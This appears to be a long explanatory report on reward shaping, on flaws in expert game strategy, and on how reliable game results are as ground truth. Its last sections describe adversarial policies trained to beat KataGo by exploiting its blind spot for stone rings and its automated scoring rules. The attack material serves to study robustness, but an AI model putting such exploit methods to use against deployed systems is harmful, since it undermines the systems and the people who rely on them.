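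If the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero at the end of the game, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The program can't influence this term because it doesn't choose where the game starts. Every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends on its start and end, not the route.

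The cancellation works whatever numbers the designer picks for $\Phi$, so even a wrong potential leaves the whole ranking of policies unchanged. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it takes the potential from an AI model that may misinterpret its visual input. The bonus also leaves the advantage of each move unchanged. For any policy, it lowers both $Q^\pi(s,a)$ and $V^\pi(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, so their difference, the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$, stays the same. In Klassen's row of positions, a potential that rises by 3 with each position adds 3 to the reward for a step right and subtracts 3 for a step back. Each round trip therefore still lowers the total reward by 2, as it did without the bonus.

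The potential must be zero at the end of a game, which is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the bonus, the last step yields $1000\gamma$ for the first ending and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the second, so the program chooses the ending with no reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. The potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts a game short, because the state in which play stops then counts as an ending.

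Grześ also covers settings with several learners, which matters for self-play. The best policy for one player depends on what the others do, so researchers study Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. As Grześ recounts, two research groups independently proved that potential-based bonuses neither create nor remove such equilibria. One group showed this holds even if each player has a different potential. In games that stop after a fixed number of steps, the potential must again be zero at the end.

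### Does any other kind of bonus work?

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, "may yield suboptimal policies" unless the designer makes further assumptions about the process. Their proof covers a designer who knows nothing about how actions lead from state to state, so any action might lead from any state to any other.

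This is an odd assumption for most tasks. A designer usually knows that a robot can't jump across a room, even if she doesn't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues therefore proved the converse from a weaker condition, that whenever two different states can follow the present one, two different actions can lead to them, so the agent could in principle control which one it reaches. If this condition holds and $\gamma$ is below 1, a bonus that preserves the best policies under every reward function, and in every process that fits what the designer knows, must have the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for some bounded $\Phi$. A game against an opponent doesn't strictly meet the condition, because the opponent's replies decide between some of the next positions.

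The converse still allows some other bonuses to be harmless. With a plain bonus and $\lambda = 0.005$, the conventional line in the Go example earns 0.60 and the novel line earns 0.64, so the better line still ranks first. But the designer can't know that 0.005 is safe without knowing how much better the novel line is, and nobody knows that before the program discovers the line.

### Repairing the Go example

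Suppose a master rates the empty board at 0.5, the position after the conventional opening at 0.6, and the position after the novel opening at 0.3. Her rating of the novel opening is far too low, since it wins 62% of the time when played well. The designer uses her ratings as the potential and sets the potential to zero at the end of the game.

| | Conventional line | Novel line |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of winning** | 0.55 | 0.62 |
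| **Total with 0.012 per recognised move** | 0.670 | 0.668 |
| **Potential-based bonus during the opening** | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| **Potential-based bonus over the rest of the game** | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| **Total with potential-based bonus** | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The master's mistake lowers the program's reward by 0.20 as soon as it plays the novel opening, but the program gets the difference back before the game ends. Each opening's total reward is 0.5 below its chance of winning, so the novel opening is ahead by 0.07, as it would be without her. If the designer forgot to set the potential to zero at the end and left it at 0.6 for the other opening and 0.3 for the novel one, the totals would be 0.65 and 0.42, and the master's mistake would lead the program to favor the other opening.

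A designer can also keep giving 0.012 per recognised move by setting $\Phi(s)$ to 0.012 times the number of recognised moves so far, and to zero at the end. The program then receives its bonus move by move and loses all of it on the last step. The description of the state must include the count, because $\Phi$ may depend only on the state.

A potential-based bonus is later taken back, but it still affects how a program learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that it has the same effect as changing the program's initial estimates. He compared two programs that use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and corrects an entry after every step. One receives the bonus. The other receives no bonus but starts training with $\Phi(s)$ already added to every entry of its table. Wiewiora proved that if the two programs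 go through the same experiences, they make exactly the same corrections, so their tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$. Because this difference is the same for every move in a given position, the programs also choose moves in the same way under all the usual rules.

A potential-based bonus is therefore equivalent to using the master's ratings as the program's first guesses about each position. Experience gradually replaces those guesses, so the bonus can speed up learning without limiting how well the program can eventually play. The proof covers programs that store their estimates in a table, but the equivalence can hold only approximately for a large neural network.

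### Fading the bonus out

A designer can also keep a plain bonus but gradually shrink it to zero during training. Once it reaches zero, the program trains on results alone, and the reward no longer favours the weaker line.

If the program wins a fraction $p$ of its games with the novel line, the reward favours the conventional line until $\lambda$ falls below $(p - 0.55)/6$. That threshold is 0.005 at $p = 0.58$ and about 0.0017 at $p = 0.56$. The bonus should therefore be almost gone by the time the program overtakes the experts, but the designer can't easily tell when that happens. She could find out by occasionally training a copy without the bonus and having the two versions play each other, which tests them by results rather than by anyone's opinion of the moves.

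With a potential-based bonus, the timing matters less. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) describe a version where the potential changes from step to step, so the program receives $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s')-\Phi_t(s)$. The sum of these bonuses still telescopes, and an overseer can revise her estimates as she learns from the program's games. The guarantee covers only time-varying bonuses of this form. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) surveyed twelve families of methods that adapt their rewards during training and found that researchers still don't know how fast a reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

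Fading out a bonus also doesn't give the program the experience it missed while the bonus was in force. Suppose that by the end of the fade the program plays the novel opening once in 10,000 games. It would need about 400 games with that opening to tell a 62% win rate from a 55% one with reasonable confidence, which means playing about four million games in total. That is most of the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. The estimate also assumes that the program already plays the novel opening well.

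### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem of Ng and colleagues is about which policy is best. It doesn't guarantee that a program with limited training will find that policy, or even come near it. Two potentials that both leave the best policy unchanged can therefore have very different effects in practice.

The ideal potential is the value of each position under the best possible play. It makes the program's remaining task trivial, since the bonus alone shows which moves keep the most value. A master can't provide this potential for a program that is to surpass her, because she would already have to know what the program is supposed to discover. Her estimates will be good in familiar positions but unreliable in strange ones. By Wiewiora's result, a potential built from her estimates acts as the program's initial estimates. In tasks where the program has to reach a goal, initial estimates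 that are too low can make the time it needs to reach the goal even once grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A master who underrates unfamiliar positions gives the program estimates that are too low there.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured such effects in a maze. Their program had to cross a 9-by-9 grid divided by a row of lava with a single gap, and it could see only the squares near it. They gave it a potential based on either the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring the lava, or the length of the shortest safe path. Programs with the safe-path potential learned faster than programs with no bonus. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit, and during early training it caused more than twice as many deaths in the lava.

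The deaths happened because the potential was set to zero at the end of a game. It was negative everywhere else, starting at $-1$, so falling into the lava raised it to zero at once. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step forward. Over a whole game, the bonuses added up to the same total whether the program died or reached the goal, so dying was never the best policy. But a program that hadn't yet found the goal learned from the rewards it received, and the largest of these was for stepping into the lava.

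Even the better potential sometimes failed. On a version of the maze with a wall in place of the lava and a narrower field of view, some programs that used the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not fully explain why. They also tested a plain bonus that rewarded progress without penalizing retreat, like the one for the bicycle, and none of the 20 programs trained with it learned the task. The experiments suggest that the potential-based form is much safer than a plain bonus but still depends on good advice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports similar results for a humanoid robot. Potential-based bonuses sped up its learning only marginally, but choosing the right size for them mattered much less.

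Researchers who train language models often borrow the idea without the guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the potential-based form as a guide to designing rewards for each step, on the grounds that nobody knows the true value of a half-finished proof. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar reason for relaxing the form in agents that navigate websites. The guarantee holds for any potential, so it doesn't depend on knowing the true value. It no longer applies when designers give up the exact form and the bonuses don't cancel.

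The theorem also implies that a potential-based bonus preserves any flaw in the original reward. If a hospital program is rewarded only for keeping patients alive, adding such a bonus for healthier vital signs will not change its best policy, even if that policy ignores pain and disability. *medR* (2026) rejects strict invariance for this reason, arguing that it is desirable only if mortality already defines ideal treatment. Its method still uses potentials to measure a patient's health, but uses them to change the program's objective.

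## What flaws have been found in human expert strategies?

The last section's worked example used an invented figure, with the novel line winning seven percentage points more often than the experts' favourite. Programs have found errors in real expert play that range from less than a hundredth of a point per game to the difference between a win and a draw. The size of an error matters because a very small bonus for recognised moves is enough to preserve a very small error.

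### Slotting and splitting in backgammon

In backgammon, two players race their checkers around a track in opposite directions, as the dice allow. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker hits it and sends it back to the far end of the board. The winner scores one point, or two if the loser has not taken any checkers off, which is called a "gammon". Players measure a position by its equity, the number of points they can expect to win from it. This is the position's value, as this report uses the term.

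A player who opens with 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 must decide how to play the 1. Slotting means moving a checker from the player's 6-point to their 5-point, where it stands alone. If the opponent doesn't hit it, the player can usually cover it next turn and own a strong blocking point. Splitting means moving one of the two rearmost checkers forward one point, which gains less but is less risky.

Backgammon experts have changed their minds more than once about how to play an opening 2-1. *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (2006), by the former world champion Robertie, describes the history. Players split for at least 150 years. In the 1960s and 1970s, chess masters took up the game and developed a style based on building blockades, in which slotting was automatic. They beat the older players, which seemed to prove the style right. By the end of the 1970s, one could play in a tournament without ever seeing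 a split.

TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned by playing against itself, ranked the split higher. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, that a few top players tried the split and did well with it, and that almost everyone had switched within three years.

The analysis was a rollout, in which a program starts from the position after each candidate play and plays both sides to the end, thousands of times, with different dice. The play with the better average result is judged better. This method relies on results rather than anyone's opinion of whether a play looks sound, but it depends on how well the program plays the rest of the game. If the program misplays the positions that follow one candidate, that candidate will look worse than it is.

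Sceptics raised this possibility early. When an opponent hits a slotted checker, the player often ends up in a "back game", holding points in the opponent's home board and waiting to hit a checker late in the game. The early programs played back games badly, so, as *Opening Rolls* cautioned, their rollouts might undervalue the slot. Cattanach (2000) still had the split ahead with both 2-1 and 4-1, but *Rollouts of Opening Moves* (2006), made with a newer program called GNU Backgammon, put the slot ahead with 2-1, which suggests that the sceptics were partly right.

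| Opening roll | Experts in the 1980s | Experts in 1995 | Cattanach's rollouts | *Rollouts of Opening Moves* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2-1** | Slot | Split | Split by 0.012 points | Slot by 0.0043 points |
| **4-1** | Slot | Split | Split by 0.031 points | Split by 0.0087 points |
| **5-1** | Slot | Split | Not given | Split by 0.0087 points |

The two sets of rollouts may treat doubled stakes differently, so comparisons of which play is better are more reliable than comparisons of by how much. The 2006 rollouts used 46,656 games for each main candidate, which brought the error due to luck below 0.001 points, excluding errors in the program's own play. Keith (2006), in *How to Play the Opening Rolls*, observed that the split's lead with 4-1 had been shrinking as programs improved, and thought the slot might one day overtake it there too.

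The experts of the 1980s were wrong about two rolls and probably right about the third. The experts who deferred to TD-Gammon replaced one mistake with another. All of these mistakes were tiny. Robertie called the slot with 4-1 wrong "by a substantial margin", but the margin was 0.0087 points, which is less than a dollar at a hundred dollars a point.

Tesauro gives an example of a larger error. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double 4. He used two of the 4s to hit an enemy checker and make a point, and the other two to make a blocking point. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon made the same hit but used the other two 4s to advance a pair of rear checkers from the 21-point to the 17-point, giving up what players regarded as a better defensive position. In a rollout performed by TD-Gammon itself, the program's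 play came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point. This is weaker evidence than a check by an independent program, but Tesauro reported that most experts accepted it and began to think more highly of the 17-point in general.

Rollouts also confirmed many of the experts' choices. Keith surveyed about 2,500 games for each opening roll, mostly between advanced players and experts on an online server. With a 3-1, 99.9% of players made the 5-point, and with a 4-2, 99.8% made the 4-point. In the 2006 rollouts, no other play for either roll came within 0.05 points of these.

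### Two bishops against a knight

Backgammon rollouts give estimates, but some chess endings have been solved exactly. One is king and two bishops against king and knight, which experts had long considered usually a draw. They relied partly on a defensive position that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851, in which the king and knight shelter near a corner and the bishops seem unable to drive them out.

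In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, completed a database of every possible arrangement of these five pieces. He used retrograde analysis, which works backwards from positions where the result is already certain, such as checkmate, and doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of good chess. If the player with the bishops is to move, the position is won for the bishops when at least one move leads to a won position. If the player with the knight is to move, it is won for the bishops only when every legal move leads to one. The computer repeats these two tests until it finds no more wins, and the remaining positions are draws.

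The database showed that the bishops generally win, although the longest wins take 66 moves against the best defence. The experts had misjudged the result itself, a much bigger mistake than any in the backgammon openings. However, the rules at the time let a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so some of these wins were out of reach in practice. The international chess federation, FIDE, responded by raising the limit, but later returned to 50 moves for all endings, which ruled out the longest wins again.

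The Spectator's 1991 chess column *Brace of bishops* shows that a single game is a weak test of such a belief. The columnist had reached the ending in 1975, when theorists still considered it a draw. He had no idea of the correct method, but he tried to crowd the enemy king and knight into a corner and captured the knight after 25 moves. His win didn't refute the theory, because anyone who believed the ending was drawn could blame poor defence.

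### Moves that Go teachers discouraged

Teachers of Go used to warn against invading a corner at the 3-3 point early in the game. The invader gains a little territory, but the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the centre, and teachers thought the wall was worth more. AlphaGo Master invaded early in several of its online games against professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned the same invasion without training on human games, and professionals then adopted it.

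The follow-up moves are part of the explanation. The traditional sequence ended with the invader pushing along the edge and connecting, which helped the opponent repair weaknesses in the wall. The programs often left those last moves out, so the wall kept its weaknesses and was worth less. Experts who condemned the invasion may have been right, given the moves they would have played after it.

Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol broke another rule of thumb. It pressed down on a stone from the fifth line, which lets the opponent take territory along the fourth. Players had thought this gave away too much territory so early in the game.

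Players were wrongly taught that the invasion was a mistake, but avoiding it probably did them little harm. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, an essay by a competitive Go player, points out that programs almost always rate more than ten moves about equally in the early game, so a player who avoided the invasion could choose another move that was nearly as good.

### How far were professional moves from the program's?

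Individual moves can't show how much of expert play was flawed. To measure this, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, collected about 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. In every position, they had Leela Zero, an open-source program stronger than any human, choose a move of its own. The program then estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves, and the difference was the gap:

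$$\Delta = V(s_{\text{AI}}) - V(s_{\text{human}})$$

In this formula, $s_{\text{AI}}$ is the position after the program's move, $s_{\text{human}}$ is the position after the professional's, and $V$ is the program's estimate. The gap is zero when the two moves are the same. The average gap was 3.52 percentage points, but the median was 1.68, so a minority of bad moves raised the average. The average also includes individual mistakes, such as misreading a fight that other professionals would have read correctly. An error is a flaw in human-recognised strategy only if all professionals would recommend the bad move.

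Changes in the gap over time help to separate them. The gap barely moved after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, when professionals could see the program's moves but not the analysis behind them. It fell clearly after the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, which let players see the program's estimates for alternative moves and its predicted continuations. The improvement was confined to each player's first 50 moves, which include corner sequences and other openings, where convention matters most. Later in the game, where positions rarely repeat and players have to calculate, professionals did not get measurably closer to the program.

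Shin and colleagues also used South Korea's compulsory military service as a natural experiment. Players serving in the army had little access to the programs, and their gap showed no lasting decline, while other players' gap fell. This supports the view that studying the programs caused the improvement. But the soldiers played at most about one tournament a month, so their results are noisy and the study could have missed a modest improvement.

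Shin, Kim and other co-authors published a larger study in *PNAS* in 2023. They analyzed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021 and scored each move's decision quality as 100 minus the gap, so a move that matched the program's choice scored 100 and one that lowered the chance of winning by 4 points scored 96. Decision quality and novelty both rose after superhuman programs appeared, and novel moves became associated with higher quality. The researchers concluded that the programs had improved human play by prompting players to break with tradition.

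They scored each game's novelty as 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not already in their records, so a game that left the records at move 7 scored 53. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* objects that this works for chess but not for Go. Chess players memorise whole positions, whereas Go players memorise sequences for each corner separately, so two familiar corners can easily form a combination that nobody has recorded. In the essay's example, a practice game became "novel" at move 7, although by move 36 both players had made only moves that were memorised for their part of the board.

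This also weakens the study's defence against a simpler explanation, that professionals had only memorised the program's favourite openings. The study found that the quality of play still improved after a game became novel. But if players are still reciting corner sequences after that point, this test cannot rule out memorisation. The study also covered only the first 60 moves of each game, and according to the essay, these seldom decide the result.

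The essay slightly overstates its case by treating the improvement found in the 2021 paper as limited to the first 60 moves of a game. The paper counted each player's moves separately, so the first 50 moves by each player are roughly the first 100 of the game, which go beyond most memorised corner sequences.

The objection is about whether professionals *understand* the game better now, and it does not show that their old openings were good. If players raised their decision quality merely by copying the program's openings, the openings they gave up were worse by the program's measure. The criticism therefore does not undermine the evidence for shared flaws in opening play, though the claim that the programs made people more creative is much less secure.

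The measure makes early errors look larger than late ones. According to the essay, a mistake worth one point of territory early in an even game can lower the chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points, while the same mistake barely changes it once one side is far ahead. This matters less when comparing the same stage of the game in different years. A more basic problem is that Leela Zero, the program used to evaluate the moves, is one of the programs the professionals were studying. If it overrated a move, players who copied that move would have appeared to improve. The reversal over the 2-1 in backgammon shows that this can happen, although a program far stronger than the players who study it is unlikely to be wrong about most of the openings it changed.

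### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Lisa Schut and colleagues, working with Google DeepMind, studied whether top chess players could learn from AlphaZero. They looked for patterns in its network's internal activity that separated the lines it chose from those it rejected. A pattern counted as a useful concept only if it helped another network choose better moves and was poorly represented in human games.

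Four leading grandmasters then took part in an experiment. They tried puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often on the new puzzles, though some improved much more than others.

This suggests that even top players had been missing ideas that they could learn from examples. The experiment had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from getting used to the puzzles. Answers were counted as correct if they matched the moves AlphaZero chose, so the grandmasters' scores measure agreement with the program and only indirectly measure strength at chess.

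### A shorter way to multiply matrices

Games are unusual because a strong program can be used to check human play, so a case from mathematics is a useful comparison. The method taught in school for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice, first to the blocks and then within them, takes $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications.

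In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, which works even if the entries are complex numbers. AlphaEvolve uses language models trained on human writing to propose changes to computer programs, tests the results automatically, and builds on the proposals that score best. Anyone can check the method without trusting AlphaEvolve by expanding its formulas and confirming that they give the right product.

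An algorithm that Abraham Waksman published in 1970 needs only 46 multiplications, but it assumes that $ab = ba$ for the entries. This holds for ordinary numbers but not for blocks of a larger matrix, so his method, unlike Strassen's, doesn't work recursively on large matrices. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind program, found a method with 47 multiplications that works only in arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$. Within weeks of the 2025 announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic turned AlphaEvolve's method into one with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers.

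The saving is about 2% for a single 4×4 product and compounds when the method is applied repeatedly to larger matrices. This finding differs in kind from those in backgammon and chess. Mathematicians had never proved that 49 was the minimum, and many would have been glad to see it beaten. They had failed to find a better method but would not have marked one down if shown it, so the gap in their knowledge would have limited a program that imitated them more than one they rewarded.

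### Why nobody noticed

A mistake in a game usually comes to light when an opponent exploits it, but an opponent who shares the mistaken belief has no reason to try. If every chess player thinks that two bishops can't beat a knight, players agree to draws, and the recorded results seem to confirm the belief. If every Go player avoids an early corner invasion, nobody discovers the follow-up that makes it work. If both backgammon players slot with a 4-1, each gives up the same 0.0087 points on that roll, so neither falls behind.

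Even a player who broke with convention could rarely have learned much from the results. The frequencies of wins and gammons in the 2006 rollouts imply that the result of a backgammon game typically varies by about 1.4 points either side of its average. If someone plays $n$ games with each of two openings, the difference between the average results has a standard error of about $1.4\sqrt{2/n}$. For a true difference of 0.0087 points to be twice that size,

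$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2 \times 1.4}{0.0087}\right)^2 \approx 207{,}000$$

That means over 400,000 games that begin with the same roll, more than anybody plays in a lifetime. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points, like the one in Sylvester's game, would take only about 1,600 games with each play, but that position was unlikely ever to come up again. Computers revealed these errors largely because they could play the same position thousands of times.

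Experts can also overlook a flaw in a strategy because the players who use it win. The players who popularised slotting won because their style as a whole was better than the one it replaced, and people credited slotting with success that came from other parts of the style. Experts sometimes correct such mistakes without a computer. Tesauro noted that human players of backgammon and Othello had already overturned many beliefs that were once nearly unanimous. But until experts correct a mistake, asking more of them doesn't help. All three commentators at the World Cup approved of Sylvester's play, and a process reward averaged over their scores would have favoured it as strongly as a reward from any one of them.

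How much this would harm a program depends on the size of the flaw. Suppose a designer in the 1980s had rewarded a backgammon program for winning points and added a bonus for each recognised move, counting slotting but not splitting as recognised. By the arithmetic of the last section, any bonus above 0.0087 points would have kept the program slotting with a 4-1. It would have lost only 0.0087 points each time, or about 0.0006 points per game, since one opening roll in 15 is a 4-1. Preserving Sylvester's play would have required a bonus more than ten times as large, and the program would have lost nearly a tenth of a point each time it reached such a position.

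## How far can the final result be trusted as ground truth?

Rollouts and databases exposed the experts' mistakes by comparing their opinions with results, so the comparison is only as reliable as the results. In a game, the result settles who won because the rules define winning. In Go, the side with more points under the rules wins. A master may be right that the winner played badly, but her opinion doesn't change the result. Researchers call a reference of this kind "ground truth".

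The final result establishes who won one game, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a particular move was good or whether the winner would beat anyone else.

### How many games does it take to compare two moves?

Go has no dice or hidden information, and the extra points White gets for moving second usually include a half point, which rules out draws. So under perfect play, every position is a certain win for one side. If a program wins 55% of its games after a certain move, that figure reflects the mistakes both players make afterward, which vary from game to game.

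Suppose the program wins 50.5% of games after one move and 49.5% after another, and a researcher plays $n$ games with each. A single result is 1 or 0, so near 50% it lies about 0.5 from the average. With 0.5 in place of the 1.4 points from the backgammon calculation, a true difference of $\delta$ equals two standard errors when

$$n = \frac{2}{\delta^2}$$

| True difference in winning rate | Games needed with each move |
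|---|---|
| **10 percentage points** | 200 |
| **5 points** | 800 |
| **1 point** | 20,000 |
| **0.1 points** | 2,000,000 |

Even after 20,000 games with each move, the researcher has only a 50% chance of measuring a gap of at least two standard errors, because luck narrows the measured gap as often as it widens it.

Even a long match between two chess programs may be unable to confirm a small improvement. In the forum thread *New engine releases & news H1 2026*, the programmer of Renegade reported the results of 10,000 games between its new version and the previous one. The new version came out 92 Elo points stronger, with a 95% margin of 3.4 points either way, or roughly half a percentage point in its average score. The match was long enough to confirm a gain that large, but it could not have confirmed a gain of 2 points.

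AlphaGo Zero's promotion test was much coarser. A new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best. The standard error over 400 games is 2.5 percentage points, so 55% is two standard errors above an even score. A network equal to the current best would pass about one time in 40, and one that would win 52% of games in the long run would pass only about one time in eight, so the test rejected most small improvements.

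Training works despite the noise in results because the noise is random and averages out over enough games. KataGo, an open-source Go program that volunteers help to train, has generated more than 106 million games. A neural network also pools what it learns from similar positions, so it doesn't need 20,000 games from each one. (Working out which moves in a won game deserve the credit is a separate problem.) An expert's opinion is much less noisy, since a master who dislikes a move today will probably dislike it tomorrow, but if she is wrong, asking her repeatedly won't correct the error.

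### What a bare win leaves out

A program trained only on wins gets the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by 50. Near the end of a game it is sure to win, it therefore plays slack moves that give away points without affecting the result. This is harmless if only winning matters, but it is a nuisance for a student who wants to see the best move. Ignoring the margin also hurts a program that starts with a handicap, because every move has almost the same poor chance of winning and the program has little basis for choosing among them.

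Rewarding the margin seems an obvious improvement, but it changes the goal. Take a safe move and an ambitious one:

| | Safe move | Ambitious move |
|---|---|---|
| **Wins** | 90% of games, by 1 point | 60% of games, by 20 points |
| **Loses** | 10% of games, by 1 point | 40% of games, by 10 points |
| **Average margin** | +0.8 points | +8 points |

A program that maximises its average margin plays the ambitious move and loses four times as often.

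*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) modified Leela Zero, the program that Shin and colleagues used to grade professional moves, to predict and maximise the final margin on a small 9×9 board. After training on 1.4 million games against itself, it lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and a member of the team, although it had a clear advantage several times. In balanced positions it often tried for a bigger margin instead of accepting a narrow win, and lost as a result. It was also much weaker than SAI, a similar program trained on wins. This was one training run, which stalled early, so it doesn't prove that margins can't work. KataGo maximises the chance of winning plus a term that depends on the score, though not in direct proportion to it. If such a term is small and capped, it can lose the program only a few wins, for the same mathematical reason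 that a small bonus for recognised moves does limited damage.

The margin-trained program's measured improvement also depended on its opponents. Pasqualini and colleagues kept a running Elo rating based only on the matches that decided whether each new network would replace the previous best. Between an early network and the last one, this rating rose by about 3,600 points, but the gain was only about 1,950 when measured against a panel of SAI networks. Promotion tends to favour networks that were lucky in their matches, so the running rating accumulates luck as well as skill. The team expected this bias and used the outside panel to correct for it.

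### An opponent built to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for an opponent that would make a superhuman program fail. They chose KataGo, which learns and plays much like AlphaZero, because it was the strongest publicly available Go program.

The team trained a second program, the adversary, in nearly the same way as KataGo, except that it always played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Nothing in this training required it to become good at Go in general. When it searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to the weights, and it could make only legal moves. A beginner would lose every game to a superhuman program and learn little, so the team started the adversary against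 early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it on to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched further.

The final adversary took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| **None** | 100% |
| **4,096** | 97.3% |
| **1 million** | 82% |
| **10 million** | 72% |

KataGo is about as strong as a top European professional without any search, and far stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, but they clearly show that the attack still works against a great deal of search. At 10 million positions, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

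The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by leading it to build a large group of stones in a ring. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it, and KataGo's network evaluates these rings as almost impossible to capture. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

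Let $V^{\pi,\sigma}$ be the chance that a player with policy $\pi$ beats one with policy $\sigma$, averaged over the two colours. Self-play produces games in which both sides use $\pi$, and $V^{\pi,\pi}$ is 0.5 however good or bad $\pi$ is. A careful buyer of a Go program might want to know its worst case,

$$\min_\sigma V^{\pi,\sigma}$$

which is 0.5 for perfect play. At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo's worst case is at most 0.027, because the adversary held it to that. Mathematicians have proved that certain idealised forms of self-play converge to a policy that no opponent can exploit, but the proofs don't cover the training that real programs get.

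Self-play failed to correct the error for much the same reason that backgammon players went on slotting. Both sides share the mistaken belief, so neither exploits it. *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, estimates that rings appeared in far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of self-play games before KataGo's developers deliberately added them, too few for the network to learn a general rule. KataGo's developer made a similar point in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, saying that ordinary fights between large groups come up often enough in self-play for the network to learn them, but what it learns doesn't carry over well to rings.

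People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a skilled amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional. Other people have since beaten several leading programs in the same way. The flaw isn't unique to KataGo, since the adversary, without further training, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program.

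Thousands of players had used KataGo since 2019, and its record of wins against them was accurate, but that record contained almost no games in which anyone built a ring of stones.

### Whose rules decide the winner?

An earlier attack by the same team started an argument about what counts as a win. The adversary took one corner of the board, left the rest to KataGo, scattered a few stones through KataGo's area, and passed. KataGo, which seemed far ahead, passed too, and two passes in a row end the game.

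Two people would have agreed at this point that the scattered stones were dead, removed them from the board, and given KataGo an easy win. Programs can't discuss which stones are dead, so they need scoring rules that a computer can apply mechanically. The rules in these matches removed only stones that an algorithm could prove dead even if their opponent never answered another move. An empty region counted for a player only if it touched no stones of the other colour. The scattered stones stayed on the board under the first rule, so almost none of KataGo's territory counted under the second, and the adversary's corner was enough to win. The adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search.

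KataGo lost under computer rules, the only rules under which the attack works. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, acknowledged that some Go players doubted this was a genuine weakness. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules more often than any others, and that they had set it to play by them, with its options for humanlike passing switched off.

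That reply seems right about KataGo, but the doubters had noticed a problem that applies to results in general. A program is trained on the output of a scoring routine that somebody wrote, and the rules in that routine can differ from those of the game people think they are playing. In this case the mismatch went unnoticed for years, perhaps because it didn't affect games against people.

The team blocked the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the outcome. The earlier adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. The patch also caused a new problem in positions where either side would lose stones by moving in a certain area. The right choice there is to pass, but the patched program had to move and lose its stones.

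### Can training remove the blind spot?

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring already on the board. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

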